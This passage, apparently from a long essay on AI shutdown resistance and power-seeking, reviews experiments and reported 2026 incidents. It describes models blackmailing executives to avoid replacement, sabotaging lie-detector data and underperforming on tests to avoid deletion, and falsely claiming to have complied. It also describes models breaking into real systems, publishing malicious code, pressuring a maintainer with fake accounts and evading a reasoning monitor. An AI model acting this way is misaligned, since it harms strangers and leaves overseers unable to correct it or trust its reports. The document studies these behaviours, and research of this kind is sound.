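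Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only how models respond after receiving a shutdown request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would pass their tests, even though Thornley's theorem covers this way of interfering with a shutdown button.

### Blackmail and role-play

The best-known test is more dramatic. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. Each model could read that an executive was about to replace it, and that the same executive was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives the share of runs in which five of them resorted to blackmail:

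| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In a more extreme version, the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most models did so in at least some runs. Lynch and colleagues called this set-up "extremely contrived". They also stressed that they had given the models only two options, failure or harm, whereas a real workplace would usually offer others, such as raising an objection.

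In the main version, the company's plans conflicted with the goal the researchers had assigned to the model. Another version removed this conflict, and the emails described the replacement as having the same goals as the model. Most models still resorted to blackmail. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) cites the study as evidence that a threat of replacement is enough by itself to produce misaligned behaviour.

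The result counts against the view that models resist only to finish their tasks, since a replacement with the same goals could finish them instead. But some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement's goals, so they may still have been trying to protect their tasks. Others wrote simply that self-preservation was critical, which fits a preference to survive but could also be an imitation of threatened computers in films.

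Boudry prefers the last explanation. In his essay for Human Progress, he says that language models are very good at continuing a story and that every detail in this one pointed towards blackmail. Colleagues in the story lamented the coming shutdown as if a friend were facing execution. He quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model placed in a romance novel would produce romance in the same way.

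Anthropic has found evidence for this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the blackmail came from a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI systems in the text it had learned from.

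In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Researchers also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fiction about AI systems that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

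The effect of the name is hard to explain if models resist shutdown only to finish a task, because the task was the same under every name. The effect of the stories is more ambiguous. They may have changed which character the model imitates or what it values, and these may not be different things in a system that learned its values from text.

Readers of Human Progress challenged Boudry in the comments. One pointed out that the models in Schlatter's experiment had interfered with a shutdown while doing mathematics, where there was no affair or grieving colleagues to suggest a plot. Boudry replied that the same models complied when the wording changed, which he took as a sign of role-play rather than a stable drive. The reader agreed that the models had no stable drive, but said Boudry was still wrong to call them "completely indifferent" to being shut down. The reader argued that if we say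 a model cares about answering a question, we should also say that it cares about avoiding a shutdown that would prevent the answer. Boudry compared this to concluding that ChatGPT is in love because it can write a love letter.

Models' resistance to shutdown changes easily with the circumstances. This is good evidence against a standing preference to survive, but not against instrumental convergence, which predicts such changes. If resistance depends on whether the task is finished, cancelled or handed to someone else, models are probably protecting the task. If it depends on how dramatic the scenario is or what the AI is called, imitation is a more likely explanation. Experiments so far have found both patterns.

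Boudry concedes that role-play can do real damage, but he does not think it could lead to an AI taking over the world, because that would require long-term planning and dispositions that stay stable across situations. He says the blackmailing model only produced some text and could not have stopped the executive from shutting it down. This is a reasonable description of that test, but it is less accurate for an agent that works with real tools for a day, because such an agent can do lasting harm while playing a part for a few hours.

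*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that newer Claude models score at or close to zero on the original blackmail test. A low score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly zero after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In one experiment, training was more effective when the examples included ethical reasoning. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something unethical reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%, but when the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, it fell to about 3%.

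### Signs of a preference to survive

A test for a standing preference has to change what happens to the model and keep everything else the same. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* by asking a model for the same judgement twice. In one version, the model is the system a company already uses, and it must say whether the company should replace it with a new system that scores slightly higher on standard tests. In the other, the scores are the same but the model is the new system. A consistent model would give the same advice both times.

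The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system but replacing that system when it played the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. Grok 4 Fast did so in 77.7% of scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 61.3%, GPT-5.1 in 20.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%.

A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25%, because it would favour itself in both roles a quarter of the time. It would argue against itself in both roles equally often, so a score near 25% means little on its own. Mistral Nemo favoured itself in both roles in 75.9% of scenarios and argued against itself in both in only 0.8%, so its answers weren't random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended the other way in the same analysis, favouring itself in 3.7% and arguing against itself in 23.7%. In a separate test with real model names and published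 scores, it usually agreed to let other models replace it, including some with lower scores. Its low rate of favouring itself may therefore reflect deference more than good judgement.

The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better. At that margin, models made up reasons to keep the old one. One model wrote in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests, then wrote a plan to "mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs", none of which had come up. Longer reasoning usually reduced the bias. So did telling a model to accept replacement, which lowered the bias from 76.6% to 32.1% in one version of Qwen3-30B and from 33.2% to 3.2% in another.

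Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to compare the two systems as outsiders. The outsider's verdict usually agreed with the verdict the model gave as the new system, so they infer that the inconsistency comes mainly from the old system resisting replacement. But a model that simply argues for whichever side it is on would produce the same pattern, because the new system is always better on average and an impartial judge will tend to favor it. The models had been the "old system" for only a few sentences, which makes advocacy at least as plausible an explanation as a wish to survive. They also only gave advice and had no way to act on it.

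Zhang and colleagues gave models tools and tested them in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person gives an agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to stop for a security update that will delete it. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the motive. The 15 models, including several of the newest, did this in 26% of episodes, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, the person did not get what they needed.

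The definition is broad. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, as a conscientious employee might. Gemini 3.1 Pro is more worrying, since it acted covertly in 55% of its cases and intervened directly in 46%. Yet in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the same model obeyed almost every order to stop, including most of the fake ones. The two studies used different tasks, but the contrast suggests that a model that is very obedient when given an order can be much less reliable when left to decide for itself.

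Zhang and colleagues tested what the agents were protecting by building pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would be worse off because of a decision.

- An agent preparing data for a lie detector mislabelled deceptive examples 21% of the time when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and 7% when it would monitor someone else.
- An agent taking a knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose 24% of the time when a high score would lead to its replacement and deletion, and 5% when the score had no such consequence.
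- An agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted 10% of the time. When the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes, it resisted 54% of the time.
- Agents opposed a cost cut 51% of the time when it would remove them, and 64% of the time when it would remove an ordinary tool.

In the first two pairs, the agents protected themselves, and an unfinished task doesn't easily explain why. In the other two, they seem mostly to have been protecting the work or the people who depended on it. Zhang and colleagues found the same division when they replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode in which the agent kept its data. The share of episodes in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%.

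So something other than finishing the task affects what these models do, and its effect depends on what is at stake for them. The pairs don't show whether it is a preference to survive or an imitation of characters who have one, because either would make an agent protect itself more when it has more to lose. The effects are also modest. In both pairs where agents protected themselves, they still did the job honestly more than three quarters of the time when doing so counted against them.

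Agents resisted more often when asked to give up access or computing power than in any other kind of decision, including those about shutdown. They resisted in 69% of these episodes, and all 15 models did so at least sometimes. These results are consistent with Omohundro's prediction about resources. However, some kinds of decision appear in only two scenarios, so comparisons between kinds are rough.

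The agents' statements were a poor guide to their actions. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step the person needed but never took it, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. Anyone who read only the conversation would have thought these agents had complied. Any test that relies on asking models what they would do is open to the same error.

### When models suspect a test

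A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so tests could make models look safer than they are. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. The difference may have another cause, because the runs were grouped by what the model itself concluded, and whatever led it to treat the situation as real might also have led it to blackmail.

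Experiments that directly change how much a model suspects it is being tested have found smaller effects. When Migliarini and colleagues added a sentence saying the scenario was an evaluation, the rate for one version of Qwen3-30B rose slightly, from 76.6% to 78.7%. The rate for the other version, which reasons before answering, fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, but it had already varied by about 15 points between runs. They also altered a Llama model's internal activity. Suppressing its awareness of being tested left its rate almost unchanged, at about 56%, while strengthening that awareness lowered the rate to 40%. Models can evidently score better when they suspect a test, but in this case they suspected little to begin with.

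Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of three models. The reasoning of two described almost every episode as a test, but those models still protected themselves. Telling agents that they were being evaluated reduced the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%.

A model can also resist shutdown more because it suspects it is being tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle, and whether the real challenge was to get past it. A model that reasons this way may interfere with a shutdown because it infers that the tester wants it to. The test would then overstate how much the model resists shutdown in ordinary work.

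Biyani and colleagues built some of their tests from recorded sessions with real developers to make them harder to recognise as tests. They asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 or higher for tests built from benchmark tasks and 0.79 for those built from developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. Models resisted in 1.4% of the tests built from developers' sessions, a rate between those for the two benchmarks, so there is no sign that they resisted more when the test was harder to recognise. However, the judges were older than most of the models in the study, and a stronger model might notice clues they missed.

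### From resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and doesn't expect critics to deny that some future models will too if developers do nothing about it. He objects to the next step, which is to infer that models will probably resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Taking Schlatter's experiment as the most thorough available, he gives four reasons why it supports this conclusion only weakly:

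1. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on with the mathematics.
2. It is a single study of a single task.
3. Most of the resistance that survived instructions came from one model, Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe.
4. Clearer instructions and an explanation of the shutdown ended the resistance in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

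The second and third reasons have become weaker. Several studies, covering many kinds of task, have now found some resistance in models from most of the leading developers. Grok's successor, Grok 4.6, was among the most obedient models that Biyani and colleagues tested. The fourth reason still partly holds, because models stopped far more often when they could confirm who was asking. But some carried on even after receiving a plain order and confirming that it was genuine.

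Thorstad's first reason is the strongest. When an agent delays a shutdown to submit finished code, it shows that it gives the code some weight against the order, but not that it would give the code more weight than people's lives. Most of these tests didn't require that choice. The cancelled emergency alert is an exception, but Lynch and colleagues had removed the ordinary alternatives and didn't expect anyone to set up a model that way. A more informative test would give an agent a useful job that turns out to be dangerous, have someone explain the danger and order it to stop, and leave it an easy way to comply.

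## Models that took access they were not given in order to finish a task

Omohundro predicted that even a chess robot would have reason to break into other people's computers. In 2026 several AI models broke into strangers' computers. Their developers had given them tasks, not a goal of expanding, and they mostly took access, such as passwords, accounts and control of other people's machines.

These cases bear on the fourth premise of the no-drive argument, that an AI will turn on people of its own accord only if it has a self-expansion drive or a wish to harm them. Unlike the shutdown tests, they involved real systems and real people. But they are hard to interpret, because most of the models were doing hacking exercises and had been told to break into something.

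### Exercises that reached the real internet

Anthropic reported the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and tried to explain why its Claude models had behaved as they did. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

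In each incident, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

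Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software for someone at the fictional target company to install, but it published the software in a real public repository. Publishing there required an account, which required an email address. Getting an address seemed to require a phone number, which cost money, so the model looked for money before finding another way to get an address. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that check new packages. One firm's system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database.

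An unreleased research model was targeting a practice machine that shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine, tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that this internet was a replica. It then broke into unrelated systems nearby, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also got into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

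Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It now blames the models' biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and their recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could hurt someone. Neither fault was new, since Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already described "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success". In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

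The Mythos 5 incident is hard to reconcile with the more forgiving view in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the environment accidentally misled the models and they believed it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

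Anthropic's researchers also reran the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still took the next step outside its test environment about 45% of the time, as before. When a line in the output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the software by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

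The company's finding that Mythos 5 didn't hide what it had done is also narrower than it sounds. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that they were private, and in 13% otherwise. A monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

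The forgiving view fits Opus 4.7 a little better, which seems to have cared whether it had permission, though not enough to check. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission. In reruns, it acted against the company's system 69% of the time. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

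### The attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran similar exercises in July 2026 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar a couple of times.

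In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the volunteer who decides what goes into the software, into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in another run the model left its account details where other agents doing the same test could find them, and later added instructions for working together. So although Anthropic's four incidents involved no concealment or coordination, the same model showed both elsewhere. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

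The institute accepts part of the blame. Cyber Daily reports that a mistake in the set-up left the exercises with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. The programmer Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the testers had supplied internet access and turned the safeguards off. The access and lack of safeguards explain how the model could attack the project, but not why a model trained to be honest would invent several people to deceive a stranger.

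Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the incident in a simulation. When a job grows too long for a model to handle at once, software replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and edited the summary to add up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

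With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. It still attacked in every run with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition therefore stopped most of the attacks, while information about the victim stopped none. This weakens the hope that a model's moral understanding will restrain it, since the model could say what was wrong with the attack and attacked anyway. Five other models also often attacked when they said that this would harm real people, although for three of them the gap between what they said and what they did nearly vanished when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

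Mythos 5 also used invalid arguments to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI planted by the testers, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

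They call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they admit this is hard to establish. They guess that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish. Anthropic searched its own training records for this and found examples of biased reasoning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

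### Other cases in 2026

Other developers besides Anthropic were affected. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite similar incidents that Meta and Google confirmed. Google's model got into three outside systems.

Anthropic had also described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models. Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. In a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 justified price fixing in its reasoning and then did it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical.

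These incidents are less serious than an attack on a software project but more informative about ordinary work. A model that searches for other people's credentials is doing the sort of thing the hospital agent might do if it found a locked folder.

### Whether newer models do it less

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks are. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to see why.

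| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
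| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models never tried to attack. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was out of bounds or harmful, and GPT-5.5 because it didn't expect to succeed. A model that holds back only because it doesn't expect to succeed may become dangerous by getting better at its job. The attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over successive versions, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the rise in September. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is hard to interpret, however. In 89% of runs its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it may have attacked freely because it could tell that no real people were affected.

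Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell sharply after Mythos 5. Results from the company's own tests were mostly consistent with this. On an evaluation of biased reasoning that Anthropic had kept out of training, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had the lowest rates of its production models. The researchers also placed newer models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Opus 5 held back every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. But when placed at the point where the research model had turned to its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back.

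The size of the improvement depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, where the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, although they had almost never attacked in the institute's exercises.

Newer models also suspect tests more often. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend) in only 2% of the institute's exercises, and later Claude models mentioned this much more. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic over why newer models did better. The institute is not confident that better training explains the improvement, because the models may have behaved well only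 because they recognised the test. Anthropic has some evidence that training helped, since adding more exercises in good behaviour lowered the rate on its biased-reasoning evaluation. Both explanations could be partly right, but part of the improvement may not carry over to real work, where an agent has less reason to suspect a test.

### Careless work or instrumental convergence

These incidents can all be explained without a self-expansion drive. The research model in Anthropic's second incident is the clearest example. In replays where its instructions said it could end the task without penalty if it had a valid reason to think the environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times without any such offer. An agent that wanted access or survival for its own sake would have had no reason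 to quit. These two models seem to have kept attacking partly because they had no working way to stop.

A defender of the no-drive argument could rightly say that the aggression in the exercise came from people, who had told the models to hack something. But nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive a maintainer. The fourth premise is therefore doubtful if it covers harm of any size, because the model knowingly risked harming a stranger to finish a task, without any sign that it wanted to harm him or gain power for itself.

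It is less clear whether this confirms instrumental convergence. An AI can be careless and reason instrumentally at the same time. Omohundro's chess robot robs banks because money would help and nothing in its goal counts against robbery, and a reckless employee could be described the same way. Mythos 5 was reasoning instrumentally, in a very ordinary way, when it looked for an account, an address, a number and some money. Its restraint in the simulated exercises also fits instrumental reasoning. It usually gave up because an attack looked too difficult, much as the coffee robot leaves its switch alone when reaching it would spill too much coffee.

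Other behaviour looks more like carrying on with a task than weighing whether to break a rule. Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that had weighed the rule against the flag should reach the same answer three turns later, unless something relevant had changed. In the institute's replays, the models also launched many attacks without mentioning possible harm. These attacks may have come more from failing to consider harm to others than from judging that the flag was worth it.

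The instrumental convergence thesis is also about many different goals leading to the same behaviour, and most of these models had the same goal. If a model is asked to break into one computer and breaks into another, that is little evidence of convergence. The agents that resisted giving up access or computing power in the tests by Zhang and colleagues are slightly better evidence, because their tasks were more varied.

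A better test would use a task that has nothing to do with security. Suppose an agent moving hospital records finds another department's password, which would let it finish an hour sooner. A careless agent may use the password without considering whose it is, and a prominent reminder should usually stop it. An agent that reasons instrumentally can be expected to use the password only when saving the hour matters, and to have no further use for it if the administrator cancels the transfer. If it expects more jobs like this one, though, it has a reason to keep a copy.

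An agent with a self-expansion drive would want the password even if it didn't help move records, and would keep it after its last job ended. The informative cases are therefore those where the access doesn't help with the task or the task has ended. None of Anthropic's incidents is such a case. Three of the models lost access or ran out of time or tokens while still looking for the flag, and the research model backed off when it recognised a real company.

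Seeking power would also mean gaining more control than the task needs and keeping it from people who want it back. Mythos 5 came closest when it shared its account with other agents and considered taking on a new identity after someone challenged it, but both served the exercise. The incidents support the idea that some agents will take power they weren't given when it helps. Thorstad's third claim is much stronger, because it concerns agents that seek enough power to end human control for good. An agent whose task lasted for years and needed a great deal of computing power might have reason to go much further, even if it were no more ambitious than these models.
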